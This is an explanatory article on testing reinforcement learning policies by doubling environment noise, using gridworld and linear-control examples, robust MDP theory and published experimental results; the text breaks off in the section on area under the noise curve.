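# Testing a policy's robustness by doubling the randomness of its environment

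## How the doubled-noise test works

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and learns to collect more rewards. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. Most environments of practical interest contain some randomness. For example, sensors misread, motors overshoot, and the wind changes. Researchers call this randomness stochasticity, or noise, and a policy may well face more of it later than it did in training.

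The doubled-noise test is a quick check of how well a policy handles a more random environment. Researchers run a trained policy in its training environment, then in a copy with one noise setting doubled. They report how far the policy's reward drops and how much more often it breaks a safety limit. They usually call this out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, meaning robustness to test conditions that differ statistically from the training conditions.

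### A path beside a cliff

*Cliff Walking*, a practice problem from Gymnasium, an open-source library of reinforcement learning environments, illustrates the definitions. It is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent, which the policy controls, starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right one. The ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move against the outer wall leaves it in place. Each step earns a reward of −1, but a step into the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode, one complete run of the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal. The quickest route goes up one row, along the cliff's edge and down again, which takes 13 moves and earns −13. A more cautious route along the top row takes 17 moves and earns −17.

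To add noise, the environment ignores the agent's chosen direction with probability 0.1 on each move (the slip probability) and instead picks one of the four directions uniformly at random. The random direction matches the chosen one a quarter of the time, so the agent strays on 7.5% of its moves. *Bad-Policy Density* (2021), a paper on what makes reinforcement learning problems hard, uses the same slip rule.

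The result is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model in the field. An MDP consists of states (here the cells), actions, rewards, and a probability for every next state s′ given the current state s and action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. If q(s′ | s, a) describes the grid without slips and ε is the slip probability, the slippery grid has

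p(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) · q(s′ | s, a) + (ε/4) · Σ q(s′ | s, b),

where the sum runs over the four directions b. The test changes ε and nothing else.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects in an episode. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) give the usual training objective as the expected discounted return, in which a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards more the later they come. The cliff example uses undiscounted returns.

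Return combines slow walking and falling off the cliff into one number, so safety research tracks a separate safety cost. The environment adds to this cost whenever the agent does something forbidden, say 1 for every step into the cliff. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies supplied by outside vendors, counts an episode as a violation if its total cost exceeds a fixed budget. The violation rate is the share of episodes that are violations. For the cliff the natural budget is zero, so one fall makes the episode a violation, and a second fall in the same episode doesn't change the violation count.

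Other studies define violations differently. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), the agent crosses a grid where each pit counts 10 toward a limit of 20, so it may pass through two. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode is safe only if every state in it meets every constraint. An agent that goes through exactly one pit per episode has a violation rate of 0% by the first standard and 100% by the second, so a violation rate is hard to interpret without its definition. Task success matters too, because an agent can avoid all violations by ending every episode immediately. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the agent either breaks the limit or misses the goal.

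### Running the test

For the cliff, the procedure goes like this.

1. Train several policies at slip 0.1, each from a different training seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, and different seeds yield different policies. One may hug the edge while another keeps a row away from it.
2. Freeze the policies, so that they learn nothing from the test.
3. Run each policy for many evaluation episodes at slip 0.1. This is the nominal environment.
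4. Run the same policies for as many episodes at slip 0.2, with the same grid, rewards and cost budget. This is the doubled-noise environment.
5. Average the results over episodes and over policies, and subtract.

Freezing a policy includes freezing any running average it uses to rescale its inputs, as the policies in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) do. If the average keeps updating during the test, the policy adapts to the new noise. Many policies also choose their actions partly at random. A tester can either keep that randomness or always take the most likely action, as in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), provided the choice is the same at both noise levels. Otherwise the test mixes the effects of the policy's own randomness with those of the environment's.

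With n policies and m episodes for each, write Gᵢⱼ(σ) for the return of policy i in its episode j when the noise parameter is σ. The average return is

J(σ) = (1/nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ(σ),

and the violation rate V(σ) follows from the same formula with a 1 for each episode that contains a violation and a 0 for each that does not. Then

return gap = J(σ) − J(2σ)

violation gap = V(2σ) − V(σ).

The return gap is the return at the original noise minus the return at doubled noise. The violation gap reverses the order, so a positive number means "worse under doubled noise" for both. In an invented example, policies average a return of −20 with violations in 5% of episodes at slip 0.1, and a return of −32 with violations in 9% at slip 0.2. The return gap is 12 and the violation gap is 4 percentage points.

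Some of the return gap of 12 may be unavoidable rather than a fault in the policy, because more slipping adds steps whatever the policy does. To estimate how much, a tester can train a reference policy at slip 0.2 and measure its return there. This requires another round of training, which the basic test does not need.

Studies differ widely in how many training seeds they use and how many test episodes they run for each. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 policies per setting and ran each for 20 test episodes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* used ten seeds, with one saved version of the policy from each, and 1,000 episodes per seed. GS and colleagues trained a single policy per algorithm and task and ran it for 10,000 episodes at every noise setting. Testing a single policy suits a buyer who has to accept or reject that policy, but it doesn't show how another training run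 of the same algorithm would turn out, which a researcher comparing algorithms wants to know.

The test is appealing largely because it takes little extra computation. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 policies for four million steps each, while testing at one more noise level added 240 episodes. The test doesn't require a new task either. GS and colleagues inject noise because it saves them from building a new physics simulator. The test also imitates a common mistake, since engineers have to estimate the noise in a real machine before they can simulate it, and they may estimate too low. Zhao and colleagues included such a case, training policies at a noise setting of 0.2 and testing them at 0.4, and called it mis-specified noise strength.

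### Where the noise enters

Noise can enter through the agent's observations, its executed actions or the environment's dynamics. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, has a separate "disruptor" for each of these.

With observation noise, the policy receives a distorted reading of the state, while the environment itself stays the same. The agent on the cliff path stands next to the edge but reads its position as one row higher, so it steps down and falls off. GS and colleagues point out that this breaks the Markov property from the agent's side, because the reading no longer contains everything the agent needs to know. A policy that reacts only to the latest reading cannot average out the errors.

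With action noise, the policy reads the state correctly and picks a move, but something else happens, as when the agent slips on the grid. With dynamics noise, the disturbance comes from the environment, such as a gust that pushes the agent sideways after a correctly executed step. The distinction is partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues classify a change in where the same selected action leads as a change in transition dynamics, which would include a higher slip probability. The distinction doesn't affect the numbers for the cliff, but it can for a robot, because noise added to a motor command passes through the motor and is subject to its limits, while a gust acts on the robot directly.

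The result can also depend on how often the noise is drawn. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, wind that changes at every time step is noise, while wind drawn once and held for the whole episode is a systematic shift in the environment. A policy may withstand the first because the gusts partly cancel out, but fail under the second because a constant wind does not. Readers therefore need to know how often the wind was drawn to understand what doubling it tested.

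### What counts as twice the noise

Doubling is a convention that no theory or standard protocol prescribes. Two is a round number, large enough to show an effect in many tasks and small enough to be a plausible estimation error. Zhao and colleagues also tested at a series of noise levels and added up the returns, which treats any single level as one point on a curve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) instead reduces the noise, from a random-action probability of 0.2 in training to 0 in evaluation.

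Doubling Gaussian (bell-curve) noise can mean doubling its standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a draw from the average, or doubling its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies the variance by four, while doubling the variance multiplies the standard deviation by √2. Papers are not consistent about which one they report. Zhao and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both call their noise parameter σ a variance, although σ is the usual symbol for the standard deviation. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the step from 0.2 to 0.4 widens the noise by 41% if σ is a variance and by 100% if it is a standard deviation, and only the code can show which it is.

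A slip probability above 0.5 cannot be doubled, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, another common gridworld, the default slip probability is already two thirds, since the agent moves in its intended direction only one time in three. Under the four-direction rule, a slip probability of exactly 0.5 can be doubled to 1, but then the agent's chosen moves have no effect and every policy scores the same.

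Definitions of a slip differ too. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022), as in *Frozen Lake*, a slipping agent moves to one side or the other, never backwards or in the intended direction. An agent walking along the cliff edge with slip 0.1 therefore has a 5% chance of going over on each move. Under the four-direction rule, the chance is 2.5%, and it reaches 5% only when the slip is doubled to 0.2. One paper's nominal environment can thus be as dangerous at the edge as another's doubled environment.

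Physical limits weaken the doubling in a third way. A motor has a maximum output, so simulations cut off commands beyond it. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests action noise by adding Gaussian noise to the policy's action and then clipping the result to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a policy chooses 0.9. Clipping reduces a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 0.087, and one of 0.2 to about 0.149, so doubling the setting increases the noise that reaches the motor by a factor of only 1.7. Clipping also removes only the upward errors, so the average executed action falls from 0.89 to 0.86. A policy that works near its limits, as a fast runner might, therefore gets a smaller increase in noise than one that stays in the middle of its range, and its average action also shifts in one direction.

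### When there is no noise to double

Many popular environments have no noise. The physics engine MuJoCo, which runs a large share of robot benchmarks, is deterministic according to its *Simulation* documentation, so the same state and commands always lead to the same next state. *Cliff Walking* is also deterministic unless the user turns on its slippery option. Such tasks may still start each episode from a slightly different position, but doubling the noise has no effect once the episode is under way.

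Researchers who want noise in such an environment have to add it, and what they test depends on whether they add it in training, evaluation or both. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action in both training and evaluation. They did not double the noise, but evaluating the same policies at 0.10 would be a doubled-noise test in the strict sense, because the policies were trained at 0.05. In *Viability of Future Actions*, by contrast, training is noise-free and the action noise appears only in evaluation.

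In the cliff grid, adding slips to an environment that had none tests something different from doubling the slips already there. At slip 0 the path along the edge is the best route, and a policy that learns the task perfectly will take it, because only the agent's own exploratory moves during training can send it over. At slip 0.1 the agent occasionally falls while training, so it can learn that staying farther from the edge is worth a few extra steps. In a similar grid in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026), extra slipperiness at six cells near the cliff often makes the detour through the upper rows the better choice. Going from slip 0 to 0.1 therefore shows how a policy copes with a hazard that was absent in training, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 shows whether the margin it learned is wide enough. A policy can do badly on the first test because it learned the slip-free task so well,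 and that result is not evidence of how a policy would do on the second.

Zhao and colleagues treat the move from noise-free training to noisy testing as a separate kind of shift. GS and colleagues added noise only for the evaluation, testing their policies at levels of 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The step from 0.05 to 0.10 can look like a doubled-noise test in a table of results, but it compares two conditions that were both new to the policies.

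## What doubling the noise does to a fixed policy, by calculation

In simple environments, we can use arithmetic alone to calculate what doubling the noise does to a frozen policy. The effect depends on how many things must go wrong before the policy fails, how much margin it keeps, and whether the best behaviour changes with the noise.

### Three routes past the cliff

On the shortest route, the agent crosses ten cells directly above the cliff. At slip 0.1, each move there has a 2.5% chance of a fall, as given earlier. The agent gets across safely with probability 0.975¹⁰, or 77.6%, so 22.4% of crossings include a fall. At slip 0.2, the chance per move is 5%, and the fall rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. The rate less than doubles because some of the extra slips happen in crossings that already had a fall.

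An agent that walks one row farther from the cliff falls only if it slips downwards twice in a row. If we treat each of the ten cells as an independent chance of a double slip, with probability 0.025², the fall rate is 0.62%. Doubling the probability of a downward slip to 0.05 raises the fall rate to 2.5%. On the top row, a fall takes three slips.

| Route | Moves if nothing slips | Falls at slip 0.1 | Falls at slip 0.2 | Ratio | Difference |
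|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 22.4% | 40.1% | 1.8 | 17.8 points |
| One row away | 15 | 0.62% | 2.5% | 4.0 | 1.8 points |
| Top row | 17 | 0.016% | 0.12% | 8.0 | 0.11 points |

These figures are approximate because they ignore sideways slips, which can keep the agent at the edge for an extra move, and the first move of the episode, when the cliff lies directly to the right of the start. Including that first move raises the fall rates one row away to 3.1% and 7.3% and lowers their ratio to 2.4, which is still above the ratio for the edge.

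If a failure takes k slips in a row, its probability is proportional to the slip probability raised to the power k, so doubling the slip probability multiplies the probability of a rare failure by about 2ᵏ. A route with more protection therefore has a larger ratio, because the agent has to slip more times in a row before it falls.

### Ratio or difference

Doubling the slip quadruples the fall rate on the route one row away from the edge but less than doubles it on the route at the edge, so the route one row away looks more fragile by ratio. The edge route looks more fragile by difference, because doubling the slip adds about 1,780 falls per 10,000 crossings at the edge and 185 one row away.

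The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts failures or successes. At the edge, the share of safe crossings drops from 77.6% to 59.9%, a relative loss of 23%. One row away, it drops from 99.4% to 97.5%, a relative loss of 2%. Counting successes instead of failures therefore reverses which of the two has the larger relative change. The change in percentage points is the same size either way.

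This problem is familiar in epidemiology. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that an effect can vary between groups on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both. If the exposure and the grouping variable both influence the outcome, the effect must vary on at least one of these scales. Here the exposure is the extra slipping and the groups are the routes. Both change the fall rate, so the routes cannot be equally robust by both ratio and difference.

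*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical research, recommends giving both measures because relative effects are generally more stable across different levels of baseline risk, but exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare. Only the second point applies to the cliff, where the ratio rises from 1.8 to 8 as the baseline risk falls. The difference is more useful to someone who will run the policy at the higher noise level, because it measures the additional failures. The ratio is a warning about what happens if the noise keeps rising. Readers can work out either measure if a study reports both violation rates.

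Returns also have no natural zero, so adding a constant to them changes the percentage deterioration. In the earlier invented example, the return fell from −20 at slip 0.1 to −32 at slip 0.2, a 60% deterioration. If the designer adds a bonus of 100 for reaching the goal, and every episode eventually reaches it, the returns become 80 and 68. The deterioration is now 15%, although the policy behaves exactly as before. The return gap is 12 in both versions.

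Percentage drops make more sense when the scale has a meaningful floor. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, which score above zero even by guessing. Dividing a drop in accuracy by the whole baseline score can therefore make a model that has lost all its skill appear to have lost only about a third of it. The paper instead divides by the part of the baseline score above chance. For a policy, the comparable floor might be the return from random actions.

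### Gaussian noise and a safety margin

Slips are discrete events, but many simulators use Gaussian noise, where the size of each disturbance matters. Suppose a robot steers a course at distance d from a wall, and its position error at each step is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It touches the wall when the error towards the wall exceeds d. The probability of this at any one step is

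P(touch) = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the margin measured in standard deviations, d/σ, matters, and doubling σ halves it.

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise cuts a margin of three standard deviations to one and a half, and the probability that the noise exceeds the margin rises from 0.135% to 6.7%, a factor of about 50. A margin of one standard deviation falls to a half, and the probability rises from 16% to 31%, a factor of just under two. If the tester doubles the variance instead, the margin of three falls only to 2.1 and the probability rises to 1.7%. The result can therefore differ by a factor of about four depending on whether σ stands for the standard deviation or the variance.

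The table adds the chance of at least one touch in an episode of 100 steps with independent errors.

| Margin at nominal noise | One step, nominal | One step, doubled | 100 steps, nominal | 100 steps, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 31% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | 6.7% | 12.6% | 99.9% |
| 6 standard deviations | 0.0000001% | 0.135% | 0.00001% | 12.6% |

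The violation gap is almost zero for the narrowest margin, 87 points for the middle one and 13 points for the widest. The narrowest margin has the smallest gap only because the robot already touches the wall in practically every episode. A small violation gap can come from a very safe policy or from one that almost always fails, and we need the nominal violation rate to tell them apart.

A real policy's margin varies along its path, and the narrowest points contribute disproportionately to its violation rate. A robot that keeps six standard deviations from the wall for 99 steps and three for the remaining one has a violation rate of about 0.1% at nominal noise and roughly 18% at doubled noise. The narrow step contributes more than a third of that 18%.

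### A linear controller

In both examples so far, doubling the noise separated cautious behaviour from risky behaviour. There is a standard class of control problems where it cannot do this. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. The simplest version is

x′ = x + u + w,  with cost x² + u² at each step.

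Here x is the distance from a target, u is the correction the controller applies, and w is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The controller is penalized both for being far from the target and for making large corrections. A linear controller applies u = −Kx, where the gain K is the fraction of the error it corrects at each step.

Substituting the controller gives x′ = (1 − K)x + w. If K lies between 0 and 2, the system is stable and the variance of x settles at a value v that satisfies v = (1 − K)²v + σ². Solving for v gives σ²/(K(2 − K)), and the average cost per step is

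C(K, σ) = σ² · (1 + K²) / (K(2 − K)).

Outside that range, errors accumulate without limit. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) states more generally that a fixed linear controller has a finite average cost exactly when it makes the system stable.

The noise enters the formula only through the factor σ², so doubling the standard deviation multiplies the cost by four for every stabilising gain and does not change which gain has the lowest cost. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K² + K − 1 = 0, so the best gain is 0.618. Its cost per step is 1.62 with σ = 1 and 6.47 with σ = 2. For a more sluggish controller with gain 0.3, the cost rises from 2.14 to 8.55.

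The return is the negative of the cost, so the return gaps are 4.85 and 6.41. Each gap is exactly three times the controller's nominal cost, so it can be calculated from that cost without running the test.

The result also holds in higher dimensions. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, show that the best controller in such problems does not depend on the distribution of the noise, as long as its mean is zero. The one-dimensional case shows why. The expected square of the next state is (x + u)² + σ², and the action u does not affect σ², so more noise raises the expected square by the same amount for every action.

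Two common features of real machines invalidate the result. One is a limit on actions or states. Chuang and colleagues calculate the region of states in which the simple controller remains optimal despite such limits. In their model of a building's heating and cooling system, this region covers the entire operating range, but it need not in other systems.

The other is noise that grows with the action, as when a motor's error is proportional to the command. Gravell and Summers (2020), in *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, study controllers for such multiplicative noise and point out that the best gain then depends on the noise level. Suppose the correction that reaches the system is (1 + η)u, where η has mean zero and standard deviation s, while w keeps a standard deviation of 1. The same steps as before give

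C(K, s) = (1 + K²) / (2K − (1 + s²)K²).

Doubling the noise from s = 0.5 to s = 1 lowers the best gain from 0.554 to 0.414, because smaller corrections are better when large ones become less reliable. In this setting, a controller tuned to the original noise has too high a gain for the doubled noise, and the test can detect this.

### Splitting the return gap

A short identity separates the unavoidable part of the return gap from the part that is due to the policy. Alongside the policy's average return J(σ), write J\*(σ) for the best return that any policy can achieve at noise level σ. The policy's shortfall from the best is

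D(σ) = J\*(σ) − J(σ),

which is never negative. Replacing J with J\* − D at both noise levels gives

J(σ) − J(2σ) = [J\*(σ) − J\*(2σ)] + [D(2σ) − D(σ)].

The first bracket is the fall in the best achievable return, which no policy can avoid. The second is the growth in the policy's shortfall from that best return. For the linear controllers, with costs in place of returns, the split is:

| What doubles | Gain | Cost, nominal | Cost, doubled | Gap | Rise in best cost | Growth in shortfall |
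|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive noise w | 0.618 | 1.62 | 6.47 | 4.85 | 4.85 | 0 |
| Additive noise w | 0.3 | 2.14 | 8.55 | 6.41 | 4.85 | 1.56 |
| Motor error η | 0.554 | 1.80 | 2.65 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Motor error η | 0.3 | 2.24 | 2.60 | 0.36 | 0.61 | −0.25 |

With additive noise, the best controller's whole gap is unavoidable. The sluggish controller's shortfall grows by 1.56 only because doubling the noise quadruples all costs. Its cost is 32% higher than the best controller's at both noise levels, so it would be hard to justify calling it less robust.

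The controller with gain 0.554 is optimal at the original noise level but falls 0.23 short of the optimum when the motor error is doubled. The controller with gain 0.3 is clearly worse at the original level, but its lower gain suits the noisier system, so its shortfall shrinks and it performs slightly better than the first controller. Doubling the noise therefore reverses their ranking, a change that the results at the original noise level did not show.

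The tester knows J(σ) and J(2σ) but not J\*, so the two brackets cannot be separated from the gap alone. A gap of 12 could be a fall of 12 in the best return with no growth in the shortfall, or a fall of 2 with a growth of 10. The return of a reference policy at 2σ can be used to estimate J\*(2σ). Suppose the cliff policies' return falls from −20 at slip 0.1 to −32 at slip 0.2, where reference policies reach −28. If −20 was close to the best possible at slip 0.1, then about 8 of the 12 points were unavoidable and about 4 are due to the mismatch. If training left the reference policies short of the best return, this calculation overstates the environment's share of the gap.

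Researchers also call the shortfall "regret". Gravell and Summers measure it by subtracting the optimal controller's average cost, which they can compute because they simulate a known linear system. Nobody can compute the optimum for a neural network policy in a complex simulator, so researchers have to compare the policy with another trained policy instead.

The split also explains why a useless policy can get a perfect score, a return gap of zero. Suppose a walking robot never moves and earns 0 in every episode, while doubling the noise lowers the best possible return from 100 to 80. The best return falls by 20, but the robot's shortfall from it also shrinks by 20, so the two changes cancel and the gap is zero. The same is true of any policy whose return does not depend on the noise, however low that return is.

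*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for systems that predict the movements of road users, avoids this problem by scoring robustness in two ways. It measures "stability" against the model's own performance without the shift, and "quality" against a naive baseline. The return gap measures only stability. Comparing the policy's return at doubled noise with the return of a reference policy or a trivial one measures quality.

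### How far out of distribution the test goes

Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 makes slips more frequent but adds no new kinds of slip, so the new environment is out-of-distribution only in a limited sense.

Gaussian noise can produce a disturbance of any size at either noise level, but doubling it regularly produces disturbances that the policy very likely never met in training. With one noise source, a disturbance of more than six nominal standard deviations has about a 1% chance of appearing even once in four million training steps. At doubled noise, it appears nearly three times in every thousand steps. If the noise has hard limits, doubling its range adds disturbances that were impossible before. For example, when a uniform disturbance goes from ±1 to ±2, half of all draws fall outside the range the policy met in training.

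The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on such differences. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)),

which is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of how strongly an outcome favours p over q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and infinite if p allows an outcome that q rules out, as in the uniform example.

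Here p is the distribution under doubled noise and q is the distribution under nominal noise. When the slip probability doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the divergence for whether the agent slips is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.044 nats per step. An observer who sees only where the agent lands gets less information, 0.032 nats per step, because a quarter of slips move the agent in the direction it chose. For Gaussian noise with a doubled standard deviation, the divergence is 3/2 − ln 2, or 0.81 nats for each noise source, whatever the original σ.

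If the noise is independent from step to step, the divergences add up over an episode. Thirteen moves on the grid total about 0.42 nats, so a typical walk at the doubled slip of 0.2 is only about 1.5 times as likely as it would be at the nominal slip, which is weak evidence of which environment produced it. A thousand-step robot episode with one Gaussian noise source totals about 807 nats, which is enough to identify the environment from that episode alone.

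The divergence measures how easily an observer could detect the change, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the change does. On the cliff edge, a change of 0.032 nats per step adds 18 points to the fall rate. In the additive control problem, the Gaussian noise changes by 0.81 nats per step, yet the original controller is still the best one available.

### One noise level or the worst of many

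The doubled-noise test examines one alternative environment. Research on robust Markov decision processes instead considers a whole set of them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls it the uncertainty set 𝒫, and it contains every collection of transition probabilities P that seems plausible, for example given the data collected so far. If R(π, P) is the return of policy π under P, then the policy's robust value is its return in the worst member of the set:

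min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Training for robustness means finding the policy that makes this minimum as large as possible. Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities after seeing the policy.

If the set of environments includes the doubled-noise one, the worst-case return cannot be higher than the return measured at doubled noise. A low return at doubled noise therefore proves that the worst-case return is low too, but the worst-case return can still be low when the doubled-noise return is high.

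In the cliff example, doubling the slip causes fewer falls than the worst change with the same KL divergence. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies sets that contain every P within a KL divergence of δ from the nominal probabilities, with the limit applied separately to each combination of state and action. Doubling the slip produces a divergence of 0.032 nats and makes slips more likely in all directions, including harmless ones. With δ set to the same value, an adversary can make only downward slips more likely, raising their probability from 0.025 to 0.074 per move, compared with 0.05 under doubling. The fall rate is then 53% at the edge and 5.3% one row away, compared with 40% and 2.5% under doubling.

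Finding the worst case does not require trying every distribution. If V is the value of each possible next state and p the nominal distribution, Wang and colleagues use the fact that the lowest expected value within the allowance equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ · ln E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ },

so a search over a single number λ is enough for each state and action. A finite δ still cannot introduce an event that was impossible at nominal noise. It can, however, make a rare event certain once it reaches the negative logarithm of that event's probability. For a downward slip this is −ln 0.025, or 3.7 nats, and with that allowance every first step along the edge ends in a fall.

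Experiments also suggest that the direction of failures matters. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, trained agents to cross a 5-by-5 grid with costly cells. One test varied the probability that a move succeeds. A second fixed it at 0.5 and sent every failed move in the worst direction. The scores subtract a heavy penalty for exceeding the safety budget. The best of six algorithms scored −31 on the first test and −1,259 on the second, and the other five also did far worse on the second. The tests used different failure rates, so direction may not explain the whole difference.

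Grand-Clément shows that computing the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard for a general uncertainty set, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Sets that limit each state's uncertainty separately avoid this difficulty.

The worst case can also be too pessimistic. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind, which does not choose its direction to oppose the drone. The paper also constructs a small problem where one action reaches a rewarding state with some unknown probability and another reaches it with twice that probability. In the worst case the probability is zero, so every policy earns nothing. At any other value, the second action is better. The paper therefore breaks ties between policies with the same worst case by comparing their performance in less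 hostile environments.

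## Experiments that measure return under doubled noise

For a neural network policy in a physics simulator, no formula gives the return at doubled noise, so researchers have to measure it by running the policy. Few experiments double the training noise exactly. More often, researchers train policies without noise and then test them at several noise levels, which still shows how quickly the return falls as the noise grows.

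### An early test with noisy observations

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) studied how much variety a policy needs in training. In one task, *Thrower*, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. They trained policies on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 different starting situations, then added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 or 0.2 to the observations.

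Policies trained on 100 starting situations had an average return of −49.8 without noise, −64.2 at variance 0.1 and −93.7 at variance 0.2. Those trained on a single situation averaged −99.1, −106.0 and −114.8. Doubling the variance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the average return by 29.5 points for the policies trained on 100 situations and by only 8.8 for those trained on one. The policies trained on 100 situations lost more because they started from a higher return, and they still did better at every noise level.

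The policies had trained without noise, and the variance doubled rather than the standard deviation, so this was not strictly a doubled-noise test.

The effect of doubling the noise also depends on its starting level. In *Acrobot*, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip upwards, the worst returns in the experiment are about −200. For policies trained on 100 starting situations, raising the variance from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered the return by 28 points, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered it by only 14, because the return was already near that minimum. In *Reacher*, where an arm moves its tip to a target, raising the variance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the return by 0.3 points. In *Cartpole*, where a cart balances a pole, raising it from 0.001 to 0.002 cut the return from 66.8 to 35.8.

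### Doubling the noise for a simulated walker

Zhao and colleagues ran the clearest early test of this kind, training policies with noise and evaluating them with twice as much. They used *Walker2d*, in which a two-legged robot earns reward mainly for walking forward without falling. They trained 12 policies per setting with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small, limited steps, and ran each policy for 20 test episodes.

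The experiments tested three noise channels separately. Observation noise distorted the robot's readings, and action noise distorted its motor commands. Environment noise changed the robot's mass, the wind, friction and gravity at every time step. For each channel, the experiments compared policies trained at a noise setting of 0.2 with policies trained without noise.

| Noise channel | Noise in training | Return at 0.2 | Return at 0.4 | Points lost | Share lost |
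|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 0.2 | 3,036 | 1,304 | 1,732 | 57% |
| Observation | none | 2,522 | 938 | 1,584 | 63% |
| Action | 0.2 | 3,044 | 1,952 | 1,092 | 36% |
| Action | none | 2,096 | 920 | 1,177 | 56% |
| Environment | 0.2 | 3,225 | 2,660 | 565 | 18% |
| Environment | none | 3,134 | 2,529 | 605 | 19% |

Only the policies trained with noise were tested under doubled noise, because the others had seen neither noise level in training. Doubling the noise reduced their return by 57% for observation noise, 36% for action noise and 18% for environment noise. These percentages are easier to interpret than those in the cliff task because a robot that falls immediately earns a return close to zero.

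Results at lower noise suggest that the difference is not mainly due to a setting of 0.2 being a more severe disturbance in some channels than in others. When Zhao and colleagues raised the noise from zero to 0.2, the training level, the same policies' return fell by 18%, 15% and 14% respectively. The three channels did similar damage up to that level and then diverged, so a tester who had seen only those results would have had little warning. Raising environment noise from zero to 0.2 lowered the return by 536 points, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered it by another 565. For observation noise, the corresponding drops were 647 and 1,732 points.

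Under observation noise, the return gap gives a misleading comparison of the two training methods. The policies trained with noise scored higher at both noise levels and lost a smaller share of their return, but they had the larger gap, losing 1,732 points compared with 1,584 for those trained without noise. Their lead shrank from 514 points at 0.2 to 366 at 0.4, which accounts for the 148-point difference between the gaps. Both groups faced the same environments, so the unavoidable part of the gap, as defined earlier, was the same for both. The policies trained with noise are still the better choice for an environment with noise of 0.2 or 0.4, despite their larger gap.

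Under action noise, the policies trained with noise did better by every measure. Their lead grew from 948 points to 1,032, and at a noise level of 0.4 they scored more than twice as much as those trained without it. Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit from training with environment noise. In noise-free tests, policies trained with observation or action noise scored within about 2% of those trained without noise.

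The baseline for the return gap has to come from a separate test rather than the training records. The policies trained with observation noise averaged a return of 1,424 during training but 3,036 when tested at the same noise level. Policies try out random actions during training, which probably explains at least part of the difference. Subtracting the return at a noise level of 0.4 from the training return would give a gap of 120 points instead of 1,732.

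### The area under the noise curve

An engineer often does not know how noisy the real environment will be. Zhao and colleagues therefore also combined the returns at several noise levels into one score, the area under the curve (AUC) of return against noise:

AUC = Σₙ Δσ · J(σₙ),

where J(σₙ) is the average return at the n-th noise level and Δσ is the distance between neighbouring levels.

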